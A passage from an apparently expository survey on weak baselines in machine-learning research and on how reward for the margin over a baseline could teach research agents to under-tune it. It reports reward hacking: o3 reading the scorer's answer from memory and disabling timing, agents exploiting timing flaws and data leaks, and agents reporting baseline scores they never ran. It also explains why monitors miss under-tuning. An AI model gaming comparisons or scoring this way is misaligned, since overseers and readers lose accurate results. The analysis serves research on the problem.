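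Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't test the trained models, so this is weaker evidence than a re-run, although *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes it as a failed attempt to replicate the seven papers. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, which would restore some of the lost gain. The random-reward result also has a rival explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen models improved greatly even when training rewarded incorrect answers, while models from two other families stayed at a low level, and attributes this to Qwen retrieving memorised answers. The low starting scores therefore cast doubt on the claimed gains but don't establish what caused those gains.

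### An author who caught his own weak baseline

*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (Lafrance, 2026) reports a weak baseline in Lafrance's own earlier analysis. Lafrance was testing a general-purpose classifier on images, sounds, text and other data, after converting each item into a fixed list of numbers. The first version of the benchmark compared it with an untuned linear classifier, which it beat by roughly 36 to 46 points on three audio datasets.

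Lafrance then tuned the linear classifier and added XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, with 50 rounds of tuning. The three leads shrank to between 7 and 19 points. On one collection of environmental sounds, the new method scored about 64%, compared with about 23% for the untuned linear classifier and about 45% for tuned XGBoost, so the lead fell by more than half. That drop reflects both better tuning and the switch to a stronger method. On another version of the same collection, the tuned linear classifier was still the strongest baseline, and the lead fell from about 36 points to 18, so tuning alone seems to account for half of the original lead there.

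The remaining leads are still substantial, and they survived a comparison tilted against the new method, which got no tuning for individual datasets.

### Where careful re-tests found real progress

Optimizers are the clearest case of progress that survived re-testing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* tuned the optimizers equally and found none more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, though earlier papers had typically claimed 1.4 to 2 times. But the optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a matrix, instead of adjusting each weight separately, kept a consistent lead. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to roughly 500 million parameters, and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

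Muon is one of these matrix-based optimizers. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared it with AdamW on two small language models and two image-classification tasks, trying 23 candidate settings for each optimizer. They chose the best settings and froze every choice before looking at the test data. They then ran five matched pairs per task, and Muon had the lower test loss in all 20, by 12.3% on average.

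That result holds for equal amounts of training data. At equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did slightly better on language. The optimizer's calculations took up 56% to 70% of training time with the version of Muon tested, compared with 6% to 9% with AdamW. Larger models or faster code could change this, so the equal-time result is weak evidence about training at scale.

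Careful re-testers can also disagree. Another 2025 comparison, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* attributes the difference largely to batch size, since Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with much smaller batches. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a new variant of Muon saves 20% to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, where plain Muon saves about 10%. It reuses the first study's baseline setting, which is reassuring, but the people who designed the variant also ran the comparison.

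In 2018 Jimmy Lin complained that neural ranking methods in information retrieval, the study of search engines, were only beating weak baselines. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) checked this against papers that had used one standard collection of news articles. It found no upward trend in their scores, and the best results were a decade old. It also added five neural models to a strong baseline, and only one gave a significant improvement. Then researchers began to use BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text, and search results improved substantially. Lin recanted in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). His complaint about the earlier papers could still have been right, because a field can have weak baselines for years and then make a real advance.

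### Why human authors under-tune

People usually blame weak baselines on publication incentives. Journals and conferences favor positive results, and researchers' careers depend on publishing there. McGreivy and Hakim have good evidence for part of this explanation. They checked whether the abstracts of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a kind of solver widely known to be slower than standard methods, compared speeds. Only 8% did, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods. Authors evidently leave out speed comparisons that would make their method look bad.

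Selective reporting is a separate problem from under-tuning, but it can make weak baselines common without anyone intending it. A weak baseline makes a win more likely, so if mostly wins get published, weak baselines will be over-represented in published work. This would also fit the finding that articles with strong baselines claimed smaller gains. None of these studies tested whether researchers neglect their baselines because of career pressure.

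There is more direct evidence of unequal effort, or at least of its effects. Lafrance's leads and the optimizers' speedups both shrank when the baselines got a proper search. But there is usually no record of how many settings the original authors tried for the new method and for the baseline.

Copying is the easiest cause to document because the settings can be traced to their source. Many optimizer papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* names at least five that did so, and shows that changing only the learning rate in that recipe makes AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. That speedup is as large as the entire gain reported for most of the new optimizers. As in metric learning, using identical settings for every method can also be unfair. The best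 weight decay (a setting that keeps the network's numbers small) is about 0.6 for Lion, a close relative of AdamW, but about 0.1 for AdamW itself.

It's less clear how much copying explains in graph learning, because Ritzert's 67.1% doesn't separate old scores that authors copied from new runs that went badly. The rate was lower on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, which suggests that some authors don't know about the better scores. But it was also lower on a fairly new group of datasets, perhaps because there were fewer published scores for a baseline to fall short of.

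Finally, some researchers lack the expertise to find the best competing method. McGreivy and Hakim think this is common among machine-learning researchers who work on fluids, and say that even people with years of experience find it hard to predict which numerical method will be fastest on a given equation. The 20-second Poisson baseline fits this explanation well. The researchers who used it had compared several options, and tuning those options more would probably not have led them to the direct method that took 12 milliseconds.

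## Calculating the gain that unequal tuning produces

Without such a record, readers can't tell how much of a margin comes from unequal tuning, but they can calculate how large the effect could be. In a simple model, if two methods are equally good but one gets 100 tuning runs and the other gets five, the first scores almost three points higher on average.

### Two equally good methods

Suppose each tuning run of either method gives a validation score drawn from the same normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 75 and standard deviation 2. About two thirds of runs then score between 73 and 77, and the researchers keep the best run of each method. The best of n runs falls below some value v only if all n runs do. The chance of that is F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the chance that a single run scores below v. This chance shrinks as n grows, so the best score rises. On average,

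expected best of n runs = 75 + 2 × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Runs (n) | m(n) | Expected best score | Lead over an equal method with 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 77.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78.1 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 79.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 79.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 80.0 | 2.7 |

The method with more runs also wins consistently, even when neither method is better. If one method gets 100 runs and the other gets 5, each of the 105 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the method with 100 runs wins about 95% of the time (100/105).

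Most of the false gain comes from the first few runs the baseline didn't get. If the baseline gets 30 runs instead of 5, the lead falls from 2.7 points to 0.9, even though the other method still gets more than three times as many runs. The lead is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. If that were only 0.5 points, 100 runs against 5 would produce a lead of about 0.7.

How to interpret the false gain depends on why the scores vary. If some settings are better than others, the model from the 100-run search is better than its rival and will stay ahead on a held-out test. Crediting the method is still a mistake, because the baseline would have done as well with the same search. If the scores vary because of luck on the validation data, the lead disappears on fresh data.

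### The expected best score from real runs

Real scores needn't follow a bell curve, and researchers don't know the distribution in advance. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to estimate the expected best score from the runs that a team has already made. Suppose the team made B runs with randomly chosen settings, and sort the scores from v₁ (lowest) to v_B (highest). Then

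expected best of n runs ≈ Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

where the sum goes over all B scores. The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n random picks from the list all come from the lowest i scores, so the bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the best of the n. For five runs scoring 72, 74, 75, 76 and 78, the expected best of one run is the plain average, 75, and the expected best of two is 76.1.

The formula lets a team pick the same run twice, which lowers the estimate. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved this and proposed averaging over all sets of n different runs. This replaces (i/B)ⁿ with the number of ways to choose n runs from the lowest i, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all B. In the example, the estimate for the best of two runs rises to 76.4. In one of their simulations with 25 runs per network, the original formula on average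 ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order at budgets of 20 to 25 runs.

The original group replied that an unbiased estimate can still be a worse one. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of 100 real runs for each of two classifiers and estimated the best score for a budget equal to the number of runs drawn. The unbiased formula led to the wrong choice of classifier more often. When n equals B, as it did here, that formula returns the highest score observed, so one lucky run can decide the comparison. Both sides seem to be right by their own criterion, and the choice of formula makes little difference when a team has many more runs than the budget it is estimating for.

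The estimate needs a reliable error bar. Tang and colleagues found that, with 50 runs and a budget of 20, 95% confidence intervals from a common resampling method contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) later introduced confidence bands that achieve their stated coverage for any distribution of scores.

### Why the winner can depend on the budget

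Plotting the expected best score against n gives a budget curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The curves of two methods can cross. For example, a steadier method added to the toy model, with mean 76.5 and standard deviation 1, leads the original method by 77.7 to 77.3 with five runs each but trails by 79.0 to 80.0 with 100 runs each. The original method takes the lead at ten runs each, so even when budgets are equal, which method scores higher depends on the size of the budget.

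*Show Your Work* found almost the same pattern in real data. The task was to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive, and each method got 50 random trials. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected score with fewer than about 10 trials, and a convolutional neural network did better with more. The comparison also depends on whether the budget is counted in trials or in computing time. One run took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, on a graphics processor, so ten runs of the network took about as long as 250 of logistic regression.

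In another test, the group compared three ways of feeding word representations into a sentiment classifier. With less than two hours of computing, GloVe, the oldest and simplest representations, worked best. With between about six hours and a day, the newer ELMo representations worked best if the researchers left them fixed. With ten days, continuing to train ELMo on the task worked better. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo fixed, which was right for the middle budget.

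Tuning budgets are also hard to reconstruct afterwards. Random search needed about 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, although the original paper mentioned no such search. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% reported the number of tuning trials and 8% reported the range of settings searched.

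A comparison with unequal tuning budgets is still informative if the method with less tuning wins, because more tuning would not change the result. If the other method wins, the cause could be the method or its larger budget. The 2019 re-test of neural recommenders tuned only the baselines, so Mult-VAE's win over the simplest baselines is more convincing than the other methods' losses.

### How the search range can reverse a conclusion

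The range from which researchers draw the settings also affects the scores, so counting runs isn't enough. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers on an image classifier. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) beat Adam. When they also tuned Adam's epsilon setting, all the optimizers did about equally well.

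Adam divides each adjustment by a running estimate of how large recent gradients have been, plus epsilon, a constant that is normally tiny. When epsilon is much larger than that estimate, Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum, an older optimizer. Adam can therefore behave this way only if the tuning range for epsilon includes large values. Neither a wide range nor a narrow one is obviously the fair choice. Confidence intervals don't settle the question, because they describe variation within the chosen range and not the results another range would have given.

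Cooper and colleagues model the problem with an imaginary demon who wants to mislead the reader. The demon can choose the search ranges and random seeds, run as many searches as fit into an expected time t, and delete any results it dislikes. A procedure is open to deception if the demon could reliably convince the reader that method A is better, and could also reliably convince the reader that it isn't. Honest researchers make these choices arbitrarily, and the demon represents the worst case. An agent rewarded for its margin over the baseline, however, would have a reason to choose as the demon does.

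Their defence is to accept a conclusion only if the demon could not have produced its opposite in time t. One version uses random search. The researcher makes K × R runs, splits them into R groups of K, and compares the methods separately within each group. If all R groups agree, the researcher accepts the conclusion, and otherwise concludes nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe if

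R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

where γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ: no region of settings may be more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. The number of groups grows only with the square root of the demon's time, so an honest researcher can defend against an opponent with far more computing. It grows exponentially with K, however. If one permitted distribution can make some settings twice as likely as another does, K is 10, and the demon can afford a million runs, the honest researcher needs about 100,000.

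The limit on the search distributions also excludes the case that motivated the paper. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between fixing epsilon at its default and searching a continuous range, because the two searches differ by an infinite amount in this measure. Researchers first have to agree on reasonable ranges. Cooper and colleagues suggest widening a range until performance starts to fall at its edge.

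They did this for epsilon and then made 200 random runs per optimizer. They drew 10,000 small samples of runs and took a majority verdict within each, rather than requiring every group to agree. About 79% of the samples indicated that SGD was no better than Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, while one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. This looser rule is more practical, but the proof doesn't apply to it. Even the strict rule guarantees only that a reader can't be led to opposite conclusions within the time limit, not that the conclusion is true.

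### Reporting the winning run's own score

The winning setting's validation score overstates its quality, and a longer search increases the overstatement. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this for language models, where tuning often means trying many prompts, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They simulated two systems whose prompts all had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and tested each prompt on 500 questions. On average, the best prompt's score overstated its true accuracy by 1.5 points when it was chosen from 3 prompts and by 4.0 points when it was chosen from 50.

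When one system had 50 prompts and the other had 3, the first came out ahead 94.0% of the time. This is close to the 94.3% (50/53) predicted by the toy model's counting argument. When each system had its own set of questions, 100 prompts beat 5 only 87.6% of the time, below the predicted 95%. An unusually easy set of questions raises all of one system's scores together, so the scores are no longer independent.

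All the variation in this simulation is luck, which makes the bias as large as it can be. Zhang and colleagues also tuned prompts for 11 real models on maths and law questions. The winning prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. Much of that gap isn't bias, because the reference describes a system that picks among the shortlisted prompts almost at random, with a prompt that is 10 points more accurate only about 10% more likely to be picked. They also compared each winner's reported score with an estimate of its performance on fresh data, and the average error was only 0.22 points. On this evidence, the bias can be large in principle but was small in real prompt tuning. That agrees with what Fregonara and colleagues found when they deliberately tuned on test sets.

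No formula can remove the bias completely. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) notes that no unbiased estimator exists for the highest true average among several options when each is measured with noise. Tang and colleagues' unbiased formula estimates a different quantity, the expected highest score observed in a search. The practical remedy is a held-out test.

### Where the toy model misleads

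The toy model assumes that runs are independent, but most serious tuning violates this. Bayesian search and tuning by hand both use earlier results to choose later runs, so later runs tend to be better. The expected-best formula doesn't apply to these runs, so a team that wants a budget curve should tune by random search.

A bell curve also has no upper limit, so the best score in the toy model keeps rising as runs are added. A real method has a best setting, and once the search gets close to it, further runs improve the score little except by luck. Extending the table to 10,000 runs would therefore exaggerate the gain. *Show Your Work* makes no claim about budgets larger than the number of runs made.

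The least realistic assumption is that both methods respond equally to tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded data, with about 200 runs for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. On 49 datasets, an algorithm called BCQ beat another called IQL when both used their authors' recommended settings or the closest available ones, but IQL beat BCQ after tuning. Simple imitation of the recorded actions, which had often been near the bottom of an earlier ranking, became much more competitive. The effect of the learning rate varied a lot between datasets, so the spread of scores on one dataset is a poor guide to the spread on another.

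Years of use have narrowed the range of sensible settings for a popular baseline, so five runs may tune it better than they would tune a new method. In that case the toy model overstates how much five runs handicap the baseline, so a reader can't correct a reported gain just by subtracting 2.7 points. A reader who has the logs can instead estimate both budget curves from the actual runs and compare them at the same budget. Without logs, the table gives a rough idea of which gains unequal tuning alone could explain.

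## What a reward teaches an agent that runs both sides of the comparison

In the toy model, unequal tuning produced a false gain of almost three points. Human authors can end up with such a gain through habit or haste. If a research agent is rewarded for the size of the improvement and decides how much to tune each side, it gets more reward by making the false gain larger. Reinforcement learning can teach it to do so even if it never plans to cheat.

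### Dividing 50 runs between equal methods

Suppose the agent has 50 tuning runs to share between a new method and a baseline. As before, the two methods are equally good, each run's score comes from a bell curve with mean 75 and standard deviation 2, and the agent reports the best run of each. If it gives a runs to the new method and b runs to the baseline, then

expected margin = 2 × [m(a) − m(b)], with a + b = 50

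where m(n) is again the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Runs for the new method | Runs for the baseline | Expected best, new | Expected best, baseline | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 1.2 |
| 45 | 5 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 2.1 |
| 49 | 1 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 4.5 |

Splitting the runs evenly between the new method and the baseline earns nothing on average, as it should, because the new method is no better. A split of 49 to 1 earns about 4.5 points, of which 0.6 come from the extra runs on the new method and 3.9 from giving the baseline fewer runs. To earn as much with an even split, the agent would have to invent a method that really was 4.5 points better.

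An agent that also chooses which baseline run to report can get an even larger margin. With 25 runs of each method, the worst baseline run is on average as far below 75 as the best run of the new method is above it, so reporting those two gives a margin of about 7.9 points. Real methods can score far lower than the toy model allows. For example, a learning rate that is much too high can reduce an image classifier to guessing, which makes the margin tens of points.

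Very uneven splits are already normal. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents instructions modelled on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project in which an agent repeatedly edits a program and keeps the changes that help. They tell the agent to run the starting program once, unchanged, to set the baseline, and then to try improvements until time runs out. The uneven split does no harm there, because the agent's goal is the score itself. An agent that was rewarded for the margin and treated a rival method the same way would arrive at the 49 to 1 split just by following its usual routine.

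### Four attempts with the same new score

Group-relative reinforcement learning compares a group of the model's attempts at the same task. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each attempt's advantage. The update then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

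Suppose four attempts all produce a new method that scores 80, but they tune the baseline to different degrees.

| Attempt | New method | Baseline | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 2 | −3.5 | −1.2 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 80 | 74 | 6 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 10 | +4.5 | +1.5 |

The update strengthens attempt D most, which had the least-tuned baseline, and discourages attempt A, which had the fairest comparison. The new methods are equally good, so the model learns only from differences in the baselines. If the designer had fixed the baseline at 78, all four attempts would have earned a reward of 2 and the update would have changed nothing.

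This can happen without the agent intending to weaken the baseline. In attempt D, the agent may have run out of time, or left the baseline on its default settings because that was quicker. Over many groups, luck in the baseline scores averages out because it isn't tied to any particular behaviour, but the effect of tuning remains because less tuning gives a lower baseline score on average.

The same update can also discourage real progress. If attempt A had found a better method that scored 83, its reward would have been 5, below the group's average of 6.25. The update would have reinforced attempt A only if it had scored above about 84.7.

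Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the overall scale of the differences, so baselines of 78, 77.9, 77.8 and 77.6 would give exactly the same advantages as those in the table. In practice the new methods' scores would vary too, by enough to outweigh differences that small. But when the new methods are about equally good, which is likely on a task where progress is hard, the baselines determine which attempts the training favours.

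*Kevin* describes a similar effect when training models to write GPU kernels. Smaller models often copied the standard PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. The reward is about 1.3 for a copy as fast as the original and 0 for a failed kernel, so if three attempts fail and one copies, only the copy gets a positive advantage. The developers switched to a more capable model, but it sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the compute-intensive ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch operations.

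All this can happen only if the agent sometimes fails to tune its baselines thoroughly, because training can strengthen only what the agent already does some of the time. Agents that run a baseline once and move on meet this condition.

### Speedup ratios

When the reward is a speedup, the agent can double it by halving the new program's running time or, much more easily, by doubling the baseline's.

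In Chen's kernel experiment, an agent free to use the naive draft as its baseline could have claimed a speedup of 10.6 instead of 2.03 and earned five times the reward for the same kernel. Chen's benchmark limits this by scoring in steps, at speedups of 1.0, 1.05, 1.2 and 1.5. The cap removes the extra reward for a very slow baseline, but a baseline that takes 50% longer than it should would still earn the top score for a kernel with no real improvement.

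Chen's system also sends any speedup above 10 to a person for review. This caught two kernels with reported speedups of 61,000, which were that fast only because they returned their input unchanged. Their output was correct on the tests because the test inputs were all positive and the operations leave positive numbers unchanged. The check would miss most weak baselines, since the kernel with a true speedup of 2.03 would trigger it only against a baseline nearly five times too slow.

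The best-known case of a large drop in a reported speedup comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese company that built a kernel-writing system called the AI CUDA Engineer. In a later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard collection, and got an average speedup of 3.13. They then left out the tasks they considered compromised, and the average over the rest was 1.49. Chen reports that the speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 once reward hacking was removed, and calls this the public instance of a weak baseline. However, the two averages cover different tasks, and nobody re-tuned a baseline.

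Weak baselines were still a large part of the problem. Lange and colleagues listed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks as compromised, and marked more than 70 of those as having an inefficient baseline. They used a language model to judge which baselines were inefficient. One task was to multiply by a diagonal matrix, which rescales each row of the other matrix. A kernel that used this legitimate shortcut ran 51 times as fast as the baseline, which didn't use it. In another task, part of the calculation always came out as 1, so the kernel wrote in the 1 and ran 124 times as fast as the baseline.

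*EvoEngineer* (2025) re-measured Sakana AI's released kernels. The median speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than ordinary PyTorch, and the number of tasks with any speedup fell from 63 to 22. Against PyTorch's compiler, which is supposed to make programs faster, the same kernels had a median speedup of 1.38, so the compiled version was often the weaker baseline. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the compiled versions were the stronger baseline on the most complex tasks, where its kernels were 2.96 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only 1.62 to 1.98 times as fast as compiled versions. An agent free to choose between the two could pick the slower one on each task and truthfully call it standard. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) avoids this by comparing each kernel with the fastest of three baselines.

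In the Sakana AI case, however, the benchmark's designers had written the baselines, and every attempt at a task was measured against the same one. If group-relative training uses the plain speedup ratio as its reward, a baseline that is five times too slow multiplies every reward in the group by five, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that factor. The case shows how much a weak baseline can inflate a speedup, but it isn't evidence that an agent learned to weaken one.

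### What agents have done in related settings

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on its margin over a baseline it ran itself and then measured how much tuning the baseline got. Existing training set-ups generally reward the agent for how well its own solution performs when run, as *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), for example, the reward for each edit to a program is the validation score after that edit. *Continually self-improving AI* used a similar reward. The rewards in these set-ups don't depend on a baseline score that the agent could lower. The argument that agents would learn to under-tune baselines therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on how agents have behaved when other shortcuts were available.

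*CUDA-L1* is the closest training experiment, since its reward was a speedup. At one stage, 82 of its 250 kernels exploited a flaw in how the running time was measured. The agent also learned to reduce the task's size settings, which gave its kernel less work to do. Reinforcement learning thus taught the model to make the comparison unequal, although it did so without changing the baseline.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports more blatant cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It tested OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, where o3 cheated in every run of one task. When asked to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the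 scoring program had already computed. o3's program also disabled the step needed to time it properly.

These were tests, so o3 got no reward for its scores. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had taught the model. In the hacks METR describes, o3 also tampered with the scoring code or copied an existing answer, which is very different from giving a rival method too few runs. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench than on the other set of tasks because it could see the entire scoring function there, though harder tasks or different software around the model could also explain the difference. This difference may be more relevant here, because an agent that runs both sides of a comparison can also see everything that determines its score.

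Prasad and colleagues tested seven newer agents on machine-learning tasks in which the shortcut was in the data. In one task, the rows of a table are grouped, as if each group came from the same measuring device, and each group has its own offset that nothing else in the data predicts. The public test contains the same groups as the training data, so an agent can look up the offsets. This fails on the hidden test, which has new groups. Across three such tasks, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with groups and 16.3% on one where the data contained no pattern. For six of the seven agents, another judge found signs in at least 88% of the hacked runs that the agent had recognised the shortcut.

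This evidence about baselines is also indirect, because the experiment involved no training and the agents had no rival method to tune. The shortcuts are also easier to catch than a weak baseline. They raise the new method's score on one particular test, so a hidden test exposes them, whereas a badly tuned baseline produces a false margin on the hidden test too.

Longer searches may make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) found hacking rates of roughly 70% to 84%, depending on the model, when agents tried to speed up kernels, and the gap between measured and real performance grew as they took more steps. By contrast, Prasad and colleagues first ran the original autoresearch project with five agents and saw no cheating, even when they set unattainable targets or told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. But they ran few trials, and an agent in that project can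 make small legitimate changes indefinitely. An agent would plausibly find under-tuning the baseline at least as tempting as these shortcuts, because it takes less work and looks less like cheating, but nobody has measured how often agents would do it.

### Honesty training, monitors and equal budgets

Developers also train models to be honest and to respect what users want, and this training might outweigh the incentive. In Prasad and colleagues' tests, agents' hacking rates ranged from 21% to 76%, so the behaviour isn't inevitable, although the agent with the lowest rate often recorded no experiments at all. METR thinks more of this training, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop models from trying to exploit automatic scoring.

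However, an agent can under-tune a baseline without lying. It can truthfully report that it ran the baseline once on default settings, and it still earns extra points if the reward depends on the margin. Knowing that the user wouldn't want a shortcut doesn't always stop an agent from taking it either. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to copy the kernel's answer matched the user's intention, o3 said no ten times out of ten. If training rewards an honest agent for the margin, each group of attempts like the four above pushes it towards less careful comparisons.

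A second model can monitor the agent by reading its code. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses such a review to reject kernels that game the test, and keeps the fastest kernel that passes. This suits hacks that are recognisable in the code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* lists six types of hack seen in training, including a kernel that the program defines but never calls and one whose output the program ignores.

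Poor tuning of a baseline leaves little trace in the code, where a search with three runs differs from a search with fifty by one number. A monitor can check that number, but judging whether the range of settings suited the baseline, or whether a stronger rival was missing, takes knowledge of the field. METR makes a similar point about its own tasks, where telling a clever optimisation from a hack often takes specific expertise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that improved its measured score entirely through wording, without becoming more precise at finding defects. It used no tools and broke no rules, so a check for violations would have found nothing.

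*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Under-tuning a baseline resembles tampering because the agent controls one of the numbers that go into its reward. But the designers gave it that control, so a monitor can't catch the under-tuning just by looking for unauthorized access.

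METR warns that penalizing a model in training based on the monitor's verdicts can also teach it to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't notice. It recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring. For a margin reward, the obvious fix is to remove the agent's control over the baseline.

Designers could instead tell the agent to give both methods the same number of runs. In the toy model, this reduces the false margin to zero if the agent obeys and reports the best run of each. It would also do little harm to the research, since cutting the new method from 49 runs to 25 lowers its expected best score by only 0.6 points.

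The evidence suggests that agents often disobey such instructions. Prasad and colleagues added a rule against leakage and similar shortcuts to half of their runs, and the hacking rate was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% with the rule, but the rates for most of the other models changed little or not at all. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect.

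The wording of the instructions may affect how often an agent cheats. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project by a single author, ran o3 ten times on a task where it had to speed up a training program. o3 cheated all ten times, and it kept cheating when the instructions said that it couldn't just copy the finished model. When the instructions said that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in three runs out of ten. That is a big drop, but it comes from ten runs and one language-model judge that had been tried on only a few examples.

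A rule requiring equal numbers of runs is easier to enforce than a general instruction not to cheat, because a program can count runs and reject an uneven comparison. But the agent can still choose which runs to report. If it reports the best run of the new method and the worst run of the baseline, the expected margin becomes 2 × [m(a) + m(b)]. This is largest when a and b are equal, so the split that protects against under-tuning also gives the largest margin to an agent that reports selectively. The agent can also try many versions of its new method before the official count begins.

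A program outside the agent's control could do all the runs and report the best result for each side. Somebody would still have to choose which settings the program searches. If the agent chooses them, it can give the baseline 25 runs in a range of settings where none of them will do well.

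## Baselines in papers written by research agents

Some research agents choose their own baselines, run them and write a whole paper about the comparison. Several groups have examined such papers, or the systems that write them, by reading the code and logs as well as the text. They found that some baselines were outdated, some competing methods were left out, and some baselines were never run. These agents were not rewarded for the size of their margin over the baseline, so the faults arose without the incentive described in the previous section.

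### 117 papers by three agents

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents computer science topics and left them to think of ideas, run experiments and write papers. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (running K2.5). Each agent worked on 13 topics three times, which produced 117 papers in total. Two of the researchers then read every paper alongside its code and results, and the group concluded that none was good enough for a leading conference.

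All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related-work sections discussed newer ones. This went against their instructions. For machine-learning topics, they were supposed to include at least one simple baseline and one strong or recent one, give every baseline the same computing and tuning, and avoid intentionally weak baselines. Nobody ran the agents without these guidelines, so the guidelines may have helped a little, but they didn't solve the problem.

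Zhang and colleagues didn't count how many papers had outdated baselines. They concentrated on faults they could check against a file, such as a reported number that differed from the saved result. Their finding about baselines is an observation by people who had read all 117 papers.

One example is a paper Claude Code wrote on data cleaning, where a program applies a series of repairs to a messy table. The paper studies how the repairs affect one another. It closely resembles existing work called ShapleyPipe but doesn't cite or compare against that work, so the reader can't tell whether the agent's approach is new or works any better than ShapleyPipe.

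Three agents with access to the code also reviewed each paper. They gave the data-cleaning paper an average of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for all the papers on that topic. The reviewers were told to search online for similar work at least five times. But their checklist for experiments covered only whether the paper had at least two meaningful baselines and compared them fairly, so a paper could pass that check without the most important baseline.

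Kimi Code sometimes reported scores for baselines it had never run. An agent that invents a baseline's score can choose its own margin over that baseline. In 77% of Kimi Code's papers, numbers or settings didn't match the files behind them, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. Those figures cover every kind of mismatch, so the share of papers with an invented baseline is presumably lower. In 24% of all papers, the experiments differed from the agent's plan or from the finished text, for example because a baseline named in the plan was missing from the code.

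### A system that stops when it wins

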